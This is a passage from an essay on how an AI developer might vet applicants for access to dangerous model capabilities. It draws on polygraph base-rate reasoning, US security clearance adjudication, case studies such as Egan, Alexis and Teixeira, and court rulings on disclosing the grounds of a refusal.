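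The council went further than this complaint and advised against using a full cost-benefit calculation to set polygraph policy, because the inputs were weak and reasonable people disagreed about how to compare, say, staff morale with a slightly better chance of catching a spy. That advice also counts against letting a formula decide who gets access to dangerous capabilities, and against reporting 5.7% as if it had been measured. But a reviewer who refuses to calculate still assumes a base rate and a ratio of harm to benefit, and nobody can check those assumptions. If the reviewer writes down the ratio at which the decision would change, a colleague can disagree with it.

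### When the possible harm is enormous

Treating *H* as unlimited because misuse could kill millions of people would justify refusing an applicant over any report at all, but it would also justify refusing applicants with no reports. In the example, once the harm is more than about 2,470 times the benefit, the reviewer should refuse even applicants with clean files. A developer that admits those applicants has in effect judged the harm to be smaller than that, so it can't consistently treat the harm as unlimited when a report arrives.

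Some capabilities may be past that point, particularly in biology. For those, it is sensible to withhold the capability from everyone, restrict it until it can do less harm, or investigate each applicant thoroughly enough to lower the odds that they are dangerous. Refusing only the one applicant in a hundred who has a report would still leave four of the ten dangerous applicants with access.

Refusing access can also cause serious harm. The council considered it a threat to national security to lose essential staff because a test had wrongly marked them as risks. If a developer turns away a trustworthy security-testing firm, a flaw in a hospital's network may go unfixed until a criminal finds it.

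The objection is partly right, since *H* should vary. A report that an applicant supplies a group known for attacking hospitals concerns worse harm than a report of careless password sharing, so its threshold should be lower. The office should set typical values of *H* for each tier and type of misuse in advance, because a reviewer who has just read a frightening report is likely to choose a value that justifies refusing.

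### When dangerous applicants adapt

A likelihood ratio describes past behaviour, and dangerous applicants have good reason to change theirs. The National Research Council worried that the most serious spies would be the best at beating a polygraph, because they had the strongest incentive and the most resources. Dangerous applicants to an access programme might likewise apply through a new company whose owner nobody has reported.

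If this adaptation cut the share of dangerous applicants with reports from 60% to 30%, the chance that a flagged person was dangerous would fall from 5.7% to 2.9%. Each report would be weaker evidence against the person it names, so adaptation doesn't justify treating reported applicants more harshly. It would also make a clean file less reassuring. Malicious reports would weaken the evidence too. If rivals learned that an accusation was enough to block a competitor, and the share of harmless applicants with reports rose from 1% to 3%, the chance that a flagged person was dangerous would fall from 5.7% to 2%.

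The best response is to rely less on the initial decision. The council suggested that tests at unpredictable intervals would probably work better than tests on a known schedule, and an office could check approved users the same way. The council also welcomed measures that make spying harder regardless of who passes the screening. Vetting may deter some dangerous people from applying, though the council found little scientific evidence about what deters people.

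### When the report is secret

Many people would give a secret report extra weight because it is secret. Travers, Van Boven and Judd's *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014) reports three experiments in which people judged information to be better when they believed it was secret. Participants gave secret information more weight than public information when recommending what to do about foreign political candidates. They also rated secret documents more highly than public ones when the documents supposedly came from the State Department and the National Security Council.

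There is some reason to trust information more because it is secret. The paper accepts that secret information is sometimes better, as the intelligence blog Sources and Methods (2013) notes. But not everyone trusts it more, since secrecy markings had no significant effect on the analysts whom Mandel and colleagues tested.

Secrecy should add weight to a report only if the originator's secret reports have proved right more often than its open ones. Agencies classify information largely to protect sources and methods, and a poor source may need as much protection as a good one. People also can't correct errors in secret reports about them, as they can with public ones. Even if secrecy doubled the likelihood ratio in the example, from 60 to 120, the chance that the applicant is dangerous would be only about 11%.

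### When even the reviewer may not see the basis

An agency may tell the developer only that it objects to the applicant. The reviewer then can't judge the evidence and has to judge the agency's record of objecting. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the limit described above means that an agency that objects to 1 applicant in 20 can be right in at most 2% of its objections. If it objects to only 1 in 1,000, that limit disappears and an objection could be very strong evidence, though it can still be wrong.

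Ideally the office would know how many of the agency's past objections proved correct. A new programme won't have that record, so the reviewer should try a range of likelihood ratios. One reasonable range runs from 5, the figure for the polygraph at its most sensitive, to 60, the figure for the invented report. This puts the chance of danger between 0.5% and 5.7%. Refusal is justified even at the bottom of the range if the harm is more than 200 times the benefit, but not even at the top if the harm is less than 17 times the benefit. Between those thresholds, the answer depends on evidence the reviewer hasn't seen. In that case the office should restrict access or postpone the decision, set a date to reconsider, and tell the agency that its objection will carry more weight if the agency can say what kind of evidence supports it.

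A stated probability also needs care, because it depends on what the agency believed before it received the report. Suppose an agency says there is an even chance that the owner of the security-testing firm works with criminals. It may have started from a group of suspects in which 1 person in 100 worked with criminals, in which case its evidence has a likelihood ratio of 99. Applied to ordinary applicants, of whom 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, the same evidence gives a probability of 9%. If the agency had a specific reason to suspect this owner, that reason is also evidence, and the true probability is higher than 9%. The reviewer can ask for the agency's earlier estimate and the reasons for it without asking for the source.

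An agency might also have legal power to order a refusal. The developer then has to comply, whatever the result of its own calculation, and should record that it refused because the agency ordered it to. If it instead recorded a finding that the applicant was dangerous, a later reviewer could mistake the agency's unexplained view for the developer's own evidence and count it twice.

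## Judging a mixed record: lessons from security clearances

An adverse report is seldom the only information in an applicant's file. The owner of a testing firm might have an old conviction, a business partner abroad, good references and an unexplained warning from an agency, and the reviewer must weigh all of it in a single decision. The US government makes similar judgements when it decides who may see classified information. Its main vetting body, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), completed about 722,800 decisions on clearances and fitness for government work in the 2025 fiscal year, according to DCSA's *Mission Fact Sheet Personnel Vetting* (2025).

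### From the form to the decision

The research organisation RAND divides the clearance process into up to six steps. An employer makes a conditional job offer and sponsors the candidate for a clearance. The candidate fills in a questionnaire and may give fingerprints. After an initial screening, officials may let the candidate start work on a preliminary decision. Investigators then look into the candidate's background, and an *adjudicator* decides whether the candidate is eligible. Candidates who pass enter *continuous vetting*, which relies mainly on automated checks of official records.

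According to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), DCSA carries out about 95% of federal background investigations, but most agencies adjudicate the results for their own staff. An adjudicator therefore usually works from someone else's report and may never meet the candidate.

Adjudicators apply the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which the director of national intelligence issued as Security Executive Agent Directive 4. The 13 guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology. Each lists conditions that may disqualify a person and conditions that may mitigate the concern. The table gives some examples.

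| Guideline | May disqualify | May mitigate |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign influence | Substantial business interests abroad that expose the person to pressure | The interests are too small or routine to cause a conflict |
| Personal conduct | Deliberately leaving a relevant fact off a security form | The person corrected it promptly, before anyone confronted them |
| Finances | A history of unpaid debts | A job loss or illness caused them, and the person acted responsibly |
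| Drugs | Any misuse | The person has stopped, avoids former drug contacts and accepts in writing that a relapse may cost them the clearance |
| Psychological conditions | A professional's opinion that a condition may impair judgement | Treatment readily controls the condition, and the person keeps to it |

An adjudicator may still clear someone who meets a disqualifying condition. This is the main difference from the select agent law, under which a listed conviction means automatic refusal. The adjudicator makes a "whole-person" judgement based on all available reliable information, good and bad. Nine factors guide it: how serious the conduct was, its circumstances, how often and how recently it happened, the person's age at the time, whether they took part willingly, their motive, whether they have changed, whether someone could use it to pressure them, and how likely it is to happen again.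 Either a single serious fact or a pattern of minor ones can be enough for a refusal.

If the problem isn't serious enough for a refusal, the adjudicator can recommend approval with a warning. If it is serious enough but specific measures could manage the risk, they can recommend approval as a recorded exception.

An adjudicator who still has doubts must resolve them "in favor of the national security", which means refusing clearance. Taken literally, this would exclude nearly everybody, because no investigation can rule out that an ordinary person is a spy. Adjudicators approve most people, so they evidently don't take it literally. The rule implies a low threshold for refusal but gives no figure, so two adjudicators could follow it faithfully and have very different thresholds.

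The guidelines also allow for undisclosed reports. The foreign influence guideline lets an adjudicator count counterintelligence information, "whether classified or unclassified", that indicates an unacceptable risk, even if it describes no particular act. The personal conduct guideline treats it as mitigating if the information was "unsubstantiated or from a source of questionable reliability". The foreign influence guideline has no such condition, although secret reports are most likely to fall under it. The general instruction to use reliable information gives some protection, but an allegation that nobody can confirm or disprove still leaves a doubt about the applicant. A developer that borrows from these guidelines should apply the mitigating condition about weak sources to every ground for refusal.

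### Thomas Egan's clearance

Contractors' employees can contest a refusal at a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which publishes its decisions. The best-known mixed record, though, is that of Thomas Egan, a Navy employee, because his dispute reached the Supreme Court as *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy decided his case long before the present guidelines existed, but it involves the same considerations.

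The Navy hired Egan in 1981 as a labourer at a base in Washington state that serviced Trident nuclear submarines. He did limited work and could not board a submarine until the Navy had finished investigating him. In 1983 the Navy refused him a clearance. He had convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, and he had left two earlier convictions for carrying a loaded firearm off his job application. He had also said he used to have a drinking problem, and he had spent the last 28 days of a sentence in an alcohol programme.

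Egan replied that he had paid his debt to society. He said he had omitted convictions more than seven years old because he didn't think they were relevant, and that alcohol had not been a problem for three years. His supervisors wrote in his favour. The Navy decided that this did not outweigh the adverse information.

Under today's guidelines, the drinking would probably be the easiest part to excuse, since he had admitted it, gone through treatment and stayed out of trouble for some time. The crimes are harder to excuse because they were violent or involved guns, and there were several, so an adjudicator could not treat them as one youthful mistake. The age of the earliest crimes and his work record count in his favour.

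How much the omission counts against Egan depends on whether it was deliberate. The guideline on personal conduct covers deliberate concealment, so an adjudicator who believed his explanation could treat the omission as a misunderstanding of the form. One who didn't would add a recent act of dishonesty to the old crimes, and Egan had not corrected it before the Navy raised it. An adjudicator could not have settled this from the court records alone. The Navy also had Egan's explanation, which it could not have obtained without telling him the charges.

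Candour about past conduct often matters more than the conduct itself. In a review of appeals, the trade site ClearanceJobs reports that people refused clearance over drugs had usually failed to disclose their use or said they meant to continue because their state allowed it.

### How often the government refuses, and how good the files are

Published refusal rates vary widely between agencies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) gives rates for new cases at seven agencies in its *2015 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*. The CIA refused 8.5% and the National Security Agency 6.1%, while the FBI and the State Department refused 0.1% each and the Defense Intelligence Agency 0.0%. ODNI attributes the differences to procedure, since the FBI and the State Department may drop someone at an earlier suitability review and then do not count the case as a refusal.

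The Defense Department handles far more people and refuses a tiny share. Jones, in *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, a post on a recruitment site's blog, found 1,810 denials and revocations among 836,461 cases closed in fiscal 2021, or 0.22%, though some of those cases were not about clearances. Earlier counts were higher, averaging about 5,657 a year from 2016 to 2019 and falling to 3,793 in 2020, when the pandemic slowed the work, according to records obtained by a lawyer and reported in ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Denials and Revocations Down in 2020-21* (2021).

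Most clearance refusals for which there is a breakdown by cause concern money. In a set of contractor cases from 2017, Jones found that finances were a stated reason for 378 of 486 refusals. Debt is a reasonable concern about people whom a foreign intelligence service might bribe, but an AI access programme that applied the same test would mostly turn away freelancers who had had a bad year financially.

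These figures don't show how often clearance decisions were wrong. A refusal rate of 0.22% would be about right only if nearly all the candidates were trustworthy, and nobody has an independent measure of who was. Even the basic counts are unreliable. GAO, the congressional auditor, checked 305 official clearance statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found 191 (63%) inaccurate or incomplete. Jones points out that one agency reported adjudicating 839 top secret clearances for contractors when its own case records showed 142.

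The files used to make clearance decisions have also had gaps. In 2009 GAO estimated that 87% of about 3,500 investigative reports for new top secret clearances lacked at least one required document. Adjudicators had decided these cases anyway, though the document missing most often was proof of employment, so the estimate does not mean that 87% of the decisions were wrong. In 2014 the Justice Department alleged that USIS, then the largest private company doing background checks, had passed at least 665,000 investigations to the government without properly reviewing them. USIS settled by giving up at least $30 million in payments. Yet the agencies in ODNI's 2015 report said that their investigations contained everything required, and reported no case with too little information to judge adverse information. If an office controlling access to AI capabilities asks its own staff whether their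 files are complete, they will probably say yes even if documents are missing.

### Whether two adjudicators would decide alike

The best available test of consistency is old and small. In *Adjudicative Guidelines and Investigative Standards in the Department of Defense*, Carney and Marshall-Mies (2000) asked 14 senior adjudicators and an administrative judge, with an average of 12 years' experience, to assess 13 cases, one for each guideline, chosen for their difficulty. Each participant read anonymised files and recommended approval or refusal without consulting the others.

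On average, 81% of the participants agreed with the majority on each case, but 15 people deciding by coin toss would average about 60%. All of them wanted to refuse clearance in two cases, one about allegiance and one about the misuse of computers. They split evenly over a person with an alcohol problem and a criminal record. Agreement was lowest where people gave conflicting accounts, or where a medical expert's opinion contradicted other evidence.

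The participants agreed less with the official decisions, averaging 62% across the nine cases for which these were available. In two of the nine, almost all the participants would have refused someone the government had approved. One applicant had stated a preference for a foreign country but had done none of the things the guidelines listed. The other had had a temporary mental condition and had engaged in sexual behaviour that was legal and could not be used to coerce them. Written criteria worked best when the facts matched one of the written conditions, but an applicant's unusual circumstances may match none of them.

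Adjudicators would surely agree more often on ordinary cases, since most files contain little to argue about. But vetting offices need consistency most in the hard cases. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because 15 adjudicators with the same training could all make the same mistake.

In a survey from the same study, only 49% of respondents rated the guideline on computer misuse adequate or better, and it had the lowest average rating of the 13 guidelines. The guidelines on finances and alcohol scored best. The government has since rewritten the guidelines, but its longest experience is with debts and drinking, which have little to do with whether someone will misuse an exploit-writing model.

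### Aaron Alexis and Jack Teixeira

In 2004 Aaron Alexis shot out the tyres of a construction worker's car in Seattle and told police he had blacked out in anger. Prosecutors never charged him. When he joined the Navy in 2007, he left the arrest off his form. An FBI fingerprint check revealed it, but the investigators did not obtain the police report. Alexis told them he had deflated the tyres, and their report repeated this without mentioning a gun. The Navy gave him a secret clearance in 2008, with a warning about his debts.

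Police arrested him twice more while he was in the Navy, once for firing a bullet through his ceiling into a neighbour's flat. He left in 2011 with an honourable discharge and a valid clearance, and went to work for a contractor. In August 2013 he told police in Rhode Island that people were following him and using a microwave machine to keep him awake. His employer withdrew his access for a couple of days and then restored it without telling the government. The next month he killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard.

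In 2008 the adjudicator had a file that left out the gun and made the incident look like a prank. Skill in judging the whole person could not have supplied the missing fact. Even with an accurate report, a reasonable adjudicator might have approved the applicant, since it was a single uncharged incident and his later conduct had not yet occurred. There were better opportunities to reconsider his clearance after the second shooting and after he began hearing voices.

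Jack Teixeira's vetting failed in a different way, because officials had much of the information. In 2018, when he was 16, his school in Massachusetts suspended him after a classmate heard him talk about Molotov cocktails and guns and make racial threats. The local police then refused him a firearms permit. He joined the Air National Guard in 2019 and received a top secret clearance in 2021. In 2022 he began posting classified material to a chat group, and he later posted documents about the war in Ukraine there. A court sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2024.

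Approving him was less foolish than it looks now, because age at the time is one of the nine factors, and many teenagers say alarming things but few leak secrets. The response to his later conduct is harder to excuse. Colleagues saw him taking notes on classified material in September 2022. His supervisors told him to stop, and told him again in October. In January 2023 somebody saw him looking at intelligence unrelated to his job. He kept his access until the FBI arrested him that April.

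The Air Force's inspector general found that his unit was never told about the concerns from his background investigation, and might have acted faster if it had been. The inspector general also found that some colleagues deliberately withheld details because they feared security officials would overreact. So responding harshly to reports can make a programme less safe, by discouraging the people who see the most from reporting. An AI company's customers would have the same worry if a whole firm could lose access for reporting one careless tester.

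### Continuous vetting

For decades the government reinvestigated people with clearances every five or ten years, so Alexis could be arrested twice more without a new review. Continuous vetting is meant to close that gap. In June 2026 DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, which oversees the reform, reported that 78% of the vetted federal workforce was enrolled in continuous vetting. Contractors' staff must still update their questionnaire every five years, ExecutiveGov reports.

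Automated checks of arrest records would probably have flagged Alexis in 2008 and 2010. They would have helped much less with Teixeira, whose warning signs were things colleagues saw him do at his desk.

Most people produce no alerts. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article on the ClearedJobs.Net blog, estimates 1.13 alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled, counting only alerts that contained something new and worth acting on. Across about four million people, that comes to more than 40,000 a quarter, and the serious ones have to be investigated. The backlog of alerts that needed further investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The council rates the government's progress on managing risk as "Poor", mainly because improvements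 to continuous vetting are late. Its figures do not show how many alerts led to somebody losing a clearance, or how many were false.

An alert can harm an employee before it is resolved. A manager at the defence contractor MANTECH told a government advisory committee in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had stopped some employees from moving to new jobs or programmes, ExecutiveGov reported. Nobody had made a finding against these employees. Contractors also complained that they had no reliable timeline for resolving the alerts, according to ClearanceJobs.

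### The refusals nobody hears about

The government hardly ever finds out that it wrongly refused someone a clearance, though it may learn of a wrongful approval from news reports. A refused person never gets access, so they can't build a record of handling secrets safely, and their file looks the same as that of a spy whom the adjudicator caught.

Many people lost to vetting are never recorded as refusals. Carney and Marshall-Mies report that the Defense Department refused or revoked about 3,100 clearances and special accesses in 1998. In another 14,703 cases with disqualifying information, it never reached a decision because the person was no longer under its authority. Some of these people must have been unsuitable, and some may have given up waiting or lost the job offer, but the government never found out which. The council concedes that many qualified candidates have chosen not to work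 for the government rather than go through vetting.

Others may avoid seeing a doctor. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By The Numbers* (2024) reports that of the nearly 5.4 million clearances DCSA has adjudicated since 2012, only 68 were refused or revoked solely because of a psychological condition. That should reassure people who need treatment, but the figure doesn't measure how many people avoided treatment because they expected to be refused a clearance.

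An adjudicator therefore has a personal reason to refuse in a doubtful case. An adjudicator who approves someone like Alexis may have to explain the decision to an inquiry, but nobody holds an inquiry when a good engineer is refused and takes a job elsewhere. If an office also revises its rules only after scandals, each revision will add a reason to refuse without removing any.

The Defense Department's count of refusals fell between 2019 and 2021, so the American figures do not show a simple rise. Agencies with vacancies press for approval because they want to fill the jobs, and reviewers' caution may lead to delays rather than refusals. At an AI developer, the pressure to approve would be uneven. A salesperson will argue for a large customer whom a reviewer wants to refuse, but nobody will do the same for an independent researcher on an ordinary subscription.

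A developer could look for its own wrongful refusals. One easy method is to give a second reviewer a sample of files, without the first decision, and see how often the two reviewers disagree. This would reveal inconsistency, but not which reviewer was right. To learn that, the developer would have to admit some people it would otherwise refuse. It could pick borderline applicants at random, give them access to a less dangerous tier, and closely log what they do.

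If 40 such applicants used the tool for a year and none misused it, the true rate of misuse could still be as high as 7%, because at that rate there would be no misuse among 40 people about one time in 20. The experiment makes no sense for capabilities where one misuse would be a catastrophe.

### What an access programme can copy

The most useful thing to borrow from security clearances is written criteria with mitigating conditions. Many good security testers broke into computer systems without permission as teenagers. A developer could write that an old offence counts for little if the applicant was young, did not profit from it, disclosed it and has worked lawfully since. The developer should also define its terms. The adjudicators whom Carney and Marshall-Mies consulted asked for clearer meanings of "recent", "isolated" and "serious", but they wanted examples rather than rigid rules.

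Recording the reasons for a decision matters as much as the criteria. In 2001, GAO's *DOD Personnel* found that adjudicators had not consistently documented significant adverse facts in top secret cases, so the department could not show that it had considered them. A few lines are enough to let another reviewer dispute any part of the decision. For the owner of the testing firm, the record might read: "Agency alleges sale of tools to criminals; will not say how it knows. Ten years of lawful work, two client references checked. Advanced tier refused, defensive tier granted with logging. Review in 60 days, or sooner if the agency adds detail."

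The government also uses software to approve some easy cases. From 2009, software automatically approved about 30% of secret-level clearances at the Defense Department organisations that used it, according to *Past Achievements*, a page from PERSEREC, the department's personnel security research centre. A developer can also approve clean applications automatically, which leaves its reviewers more time for mixed ones. Automatic refusal would be much riskier, because often only a person would think to look for a mitigating fact.

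Developers are better placed than the government to recheck people after granting them access. DCSA mostly watches for arrests and debts, which are at best indirect signs of what someone does with secrets. A developer can see directly how a customer uses the model. But it would have to act on what it saw, which the government failed to do with Teixeira.

Granting early access on partial evidence is a more doubtful practice to copy. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of people going through federal vetting start work on a preliminary decision. Jones recounts that of the 486 contractor employees whom the government refused in 2017, 165 had already received interim access, and 151 of those got it only because they had concealed something. Quick checks work badly against applicants who lie, so the first stage of access should be limited enough that a liar can do little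 with it.

Other parts of the clearance system depend on powers that a private company lacks. Lying on the federal questionnaire is a crime, and candidates sign releases that open their records to investigators. In one case, the government still failed to get a police report from Seattle. A developer with a short web form would learn far less. It also has to be more careful about treating an omission as a lack of candour, because leaving out an answer to one of the federal form's specific questions may be concealment, but failing to mention something that nobody asked about is not.

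A candidate for a clearance also has a known employer, which can describe their work, watch them and take away their pass. An access programme can get similar help from an employer when it admits a company's team, but not when it admits an individual or when the doubt is about the company's owner.

Finally, government clearances take months. In early fiscal 2026, contractors' employees waited 227 days for a top secret clearance and 156 for a secret one, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), and those figures exclude the slowest tenth of cases. Mixed records are often among the slowest. In ODNI's 2015 report, agencies attributed 45% of the delays of more than a year that they could explain to "multiple issues". Anthropic aims to decide in two days for its lowest tier and two weeks for the next. In that time, a reviewer can check a company register and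 call two clients, but can't investigate an applicant's life. For an applicant with a mixed record, the realistic choice is often between a limited tier now and a longer wait for more access.

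## Telling the applicant why they may be refused

A reviewer who is leaning towards refusal can write to the applicant and hear their side before deciding. The Navy did this with Thomas Egan before it refused his clearance. A letter sent after the final decision helps less, because the reviewer then has a decision to defend and an existing user may already have lost work. If waiting for a reply would be too dangerous, the developer can suspend access at once and send the letter the same day.

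The reviewer also has to decide how much to put in the letter. OpenAI and Anthropic promise few specific reasons, but the reviewer has several options between saying nothing and handing over the report.

### Five levels of disclosure

| Level | What the applicant learns | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | Only the outcome | Sources, detection methods, other people in the report and sometimes the report's existence | The applicant can't correct a mistake and may not suspect there is one |
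| Category | The general kind of concern, such as "links to crime" | Sources and methods, in most cases | The applicant can deny the concern but can seldom disprove it |
| Gist | What they are supposed to have done, roughly when and with whom | The source's identity and the way the originator found out | The applicant can explain the conduct but can't challenge the source's honesty, and a narrow gist may point to the source |
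| Redacted document | The report's own words, with deletions | Whatever the originator deletes | The remaining details may identify a source, and the deletions may hide the mistake |
| Full report | Everything | Nothing | Sources, methods and other people are exposed, though errors are easiest to correct |

How much a developer should disclose depends on the kind of report. It can show the applicant a public sanctions entry in full. If a classifier flagged a conversation, the developer can usually identify the conversation, since the applicant took part in it. Explaining which words triggered the flag, however, would help the next person avoid them. For a former employee's tip, the developer should give a gist that leaves out anything only that employee knew. If the report came from an agency, the agency will normally want to approve whatever the developer discloses from it.

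If a developer explains every refusal except those that rest on undisclosed reports, an applicant who gets no explanation can work out that there is a report. The developer could prevent this by sending every refused applicant the same uninformative letter, but then applicants refused for unrelated reasons they could fix, such as a missing certificate, would not find out what to fix.

Whatever the level, the reason given should be true. If a reviewer falsely told the firm that its references were too weak, the firm would spend a month collecting better ones, and a later reviewer who read the file might believe the false reason.

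### One refusal at three levels

Suppose the agency's report about the security-testing firm alleges that in March 2025 Daniel Marsh, who owns half the firm, sent a password-stealing program called Keyhook to a member of a gang that extorts businesses. The agency got this from an informant inside the gang. In fact, Marsh licensed Keyhook that month to a testing company in Riga, and he doesn't know that somebody there passed it on.

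A notice that gives only the category might read:

> We are considering refusing your application for advanced access because of information that suggests links to criminal activity. You may reply within 14 days.

Marsh can deny having such links, but a criminal would deny them too. He might guess that the problem is his business partner's old conviction and write three pages about that.

A usable gist gives him something to look up:

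> We are considering refusing your application for advanced access. We have information that between January and June 2025 Daniel Marsh supplied password-stealing software to someone involved in extorting businesses. We have not decided whether this is true. Please tell us whether Mr Marsh or the firm sold, lent or published any such software in that period, who received it and what checks you made on them. Contracts, invoices and dated messages would help. If you think we have the wrong person, please send us Mr Marsh's date of birth and any other names he has used. We are withholding the source of this information and some of the details. You may reply within 14 days, or ask for longer if you need to obtain documents from someone else.

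Marsh can now search six months of invoices, find the licence and send it, and the reviewer can ring the Riga company. His reply gives the reviewer an innocent account to check, though it doesn't prove that he is honest, since he could have known what the company would do.

With the agency's consent, the developer could instead send a redacted copy of the report:

> [Agency removed], 2 July 2025. On [date removed] March 2025 MARSH, Daniel, supplied the program KEYHOOK to [name removed], a member of [group removed]. [Two sentences removed.] MARSH knew why [name removed] wanted it.

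This names the program and the month, so Marsh can find the right invoice in minutes. He can also see that the agency claims to know what he was thinking, and can challenge that claim. But if only three members of the gang knew when Keyhook arrived, the month could lead the gang to the informant. The gist therefore covers six months and leaves out the program's name.

A reviewer can test a draft gist by asking whether a harmless applicant who knew only what it says could find a document or a witness that would change the decision. It is also better to ask the agency which words in the draft would endanger somebody than whether the developer may disclose the report, because an official can quickly say "no" to disclosure but has to read the draft to identify the dangerous words.

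Telling the applicant can hurt people besides the source. If the allegation concerned a junior tester instead of an owner, the firm might fire the tester over something nobody had proved. In that case, the developer should write to the tester first if it can.

### What American law has required

In the leading American case, an aeronautical engineer named William Greene at first received a good summary of the allegations against him. Greene managed a company that built flight simulators and rocket launchers for the Navy, and in 1951 a military board decided to withdraw his clearances. He received a letter alleging that he had associated with Communists between 1943 and 1947, visited the Russian embassy and attended a particular dinner on 7 April 1947. At a hearing in January 1952, Greene explained that the Communists were friends of his former wife, whose politics he had not shared, and that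 he had gone to the embassy to sell his company's products. Senior colleagues supported his account of the embassy visits. Six days after the hearing, a review board let him work on secret contracts again.

In April 1953 the Navy Secretary reviewed the file, disagreed and asked the company to shut Greene out, without any hearing. The company's contract required it to comply. Greene lost his job, which paid $18,000 a year, and went to work as an architectural draftsman for $4,700. He got another hearing a year later and gave the same explanations. This time the board relied on confidential statements that he had agreed with his former wife's views, decided that he was not a credible witness and ruled against him. A gist gave him a fair chance at the first hearing, but it was not enough at the second, where the board judged his honesty on evidence he never saw.

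In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Greene. The court said that, under an old principle, when the government seriously injures someone on the basis of disputed facts, "the evidence used to prove the Government's case must be disclosed". Even the clearance boards normally relied on an investigator's summary and never met the informants. The court held only that neither Congress nor the president had explicitly authorised the Defense Department to take away people's livelihoods in this way. It did not decide whether using secret evidence violated the Constitution.

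President Eisenhower supplied the authority the next year in *Executive Order 10865, Safeguarding Classified Information Within Industry* (1960), which covers contractors' staff. An applicant is entitled to a statement of reasons "as comprehensive and detailed as the national security permits", a chance to reply, a personal appearance with a lawyer, and a finding on each allegation. The applicant may also cross-examine people who made adverse statements about disputed facts, with two exceptions:

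- The head of the agency that supplied the statement certifies that the witness is a confidential intelligence informant and that naming them would substantially harm the national interest.
- The head of the department deciding the case, or a special deputy, finds that the statement seems reliable and important, that ignoring it would substantially harm national security, and that the witness can't testify because of death, serious illness or some other good reason. If the reason is death or illness, the applicant learns who the witness was.

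In either case the applicant must get a summary, and the decision-maker must take into account that nobody cross-examined the witness. Only the head of the department can then refuse the clearance, and only after personally reviewing the case. That rule is clever because it makes secret evidence inconvenient to use. A department head can also set aside all of these procedures if they are incompatible with national security, but can't delegate that power either.

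President Clinton's Executive Order 12968, in the Federal Register (1995), set similar rules for people refused clearances across the executive branch. They are entitled to a written explanation as full as national security and other laws allow. They are also entitled to receive, within 30 days, any documents behind the decision that freedom of information and privacy law would release. According to ClearanceJobs, few agencies send the documents automatically, and many people without a lawyer don't know to request them or get the request wrong. An agency head or principal deputy can withhold any of these procedures by certifying that it would reveal classified information and damage national security. The order states that its review section "creates no procedural or substantive rights".

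Courts do little to enforce any of this. In Egan's case, the U.S. Supreme Court held in 1988 that the federal employees' appeals board could not review the substance of the Navy's decision. The court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, that granting one means predicting what someone will do, and that people with expertise in protecting secrets should make such predictions. It also said that doubtful decisions should "err, if they must, on the side of denials".

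Egan knew the reasons for his refusal and had been able to inspect all the relevant evidence, so *Egan* did not approve secret refusals, though it is sometimes cited as if it had. His complaint was about who could overrule the Navy. *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (Fisher, 2009), a study for the Law Library of Congress, argues that the case was originally about what Congress had meant in a statute, and that officials have since used it to claim broad and even unchecked presidential powers. Lower courts have also extended it. The D.C. Circuit's *Ronnie Foote v. Ernest Moniz* recounts an earlier case in which people sued for discrimination after the Justice Department found them ineligible for clearances, and the court held that it could not review the department's decision.

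### What European courts have required

The duty to give a gist comes mainly from cases about suspected terrorists. In February 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on 11 men whom Britain had detained without trial, partly on closed material. It accepted that the government could withhold its sources and even most of its evidence, but only if the open allegations were specific enough for the men to answer. General allegations were not enough when the decisive evidence was closed. As an example of a specific allegation, the court described one that someone had attended a training camp at a stated place between stated dates, which the person could answer with an alibi or another reason for being there.

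Four months later the House of Lords, in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), applied this to three men under control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects. The case against AF, one of the three, was essentially all in closed material. The judges allowed all three appeals and held that each man must know enough to give his special advocate effective instructions, however convincing the closed evidence might be. The minister could still refuse to disclose, but might then be unable to rely on the evidence and could lose the order.

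Lord Phillips, who gave the main judgment, did not think the old approach carried much risk of unjust results. He supported the rule anyway, because suspicion is easy to establish and often has an innocent explanation that only the suspect can give. He also thought that a suspect's family and friends would resent a punishment nobody explained to them. Lord Hoffmann agreed only because European law obliged him to, and thought the ruling might destroy the system of control orders.

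Two years later Britain's highest court declined to extend the rule to a vetting dispute. The Home Office suspended Mr Tariq, an immigration officer, in August 2006 and withdrew his clearance that December, after police arrested his brother and cousin while investigating a suspected terrorist plot, according to the Law Gazette's *Right to a fair hearing*. Nobody suggested that he was involved in terrorism, Daniel Barnett Employment Law (2011) notes. He sued for race and religious discrimination, and the Home Office wanted to defend itself with closed material. The Court of Appeal ordered it to give him a gist of that material. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the UK Supreme Court reversed that order by eight to one, according to the court's press summary. The majority distinguished a claim about employment from one about liberty, gave great weight to protecting the vetting process and thought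 a special advocate could reduce Mr Tariq's disadvantage. Lord Kerr, dissenting, thought that withholding evidence from one side denied a basic right to a fair trial.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has been stricter. *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013) concerned a man with French and Algerian nationality whom Britain refused to readmit on national security grounds. The court held that a state may withhold evidence if disclosure would endanger people or reveal its methods, but must always tell the person the *essence* of the grounds.

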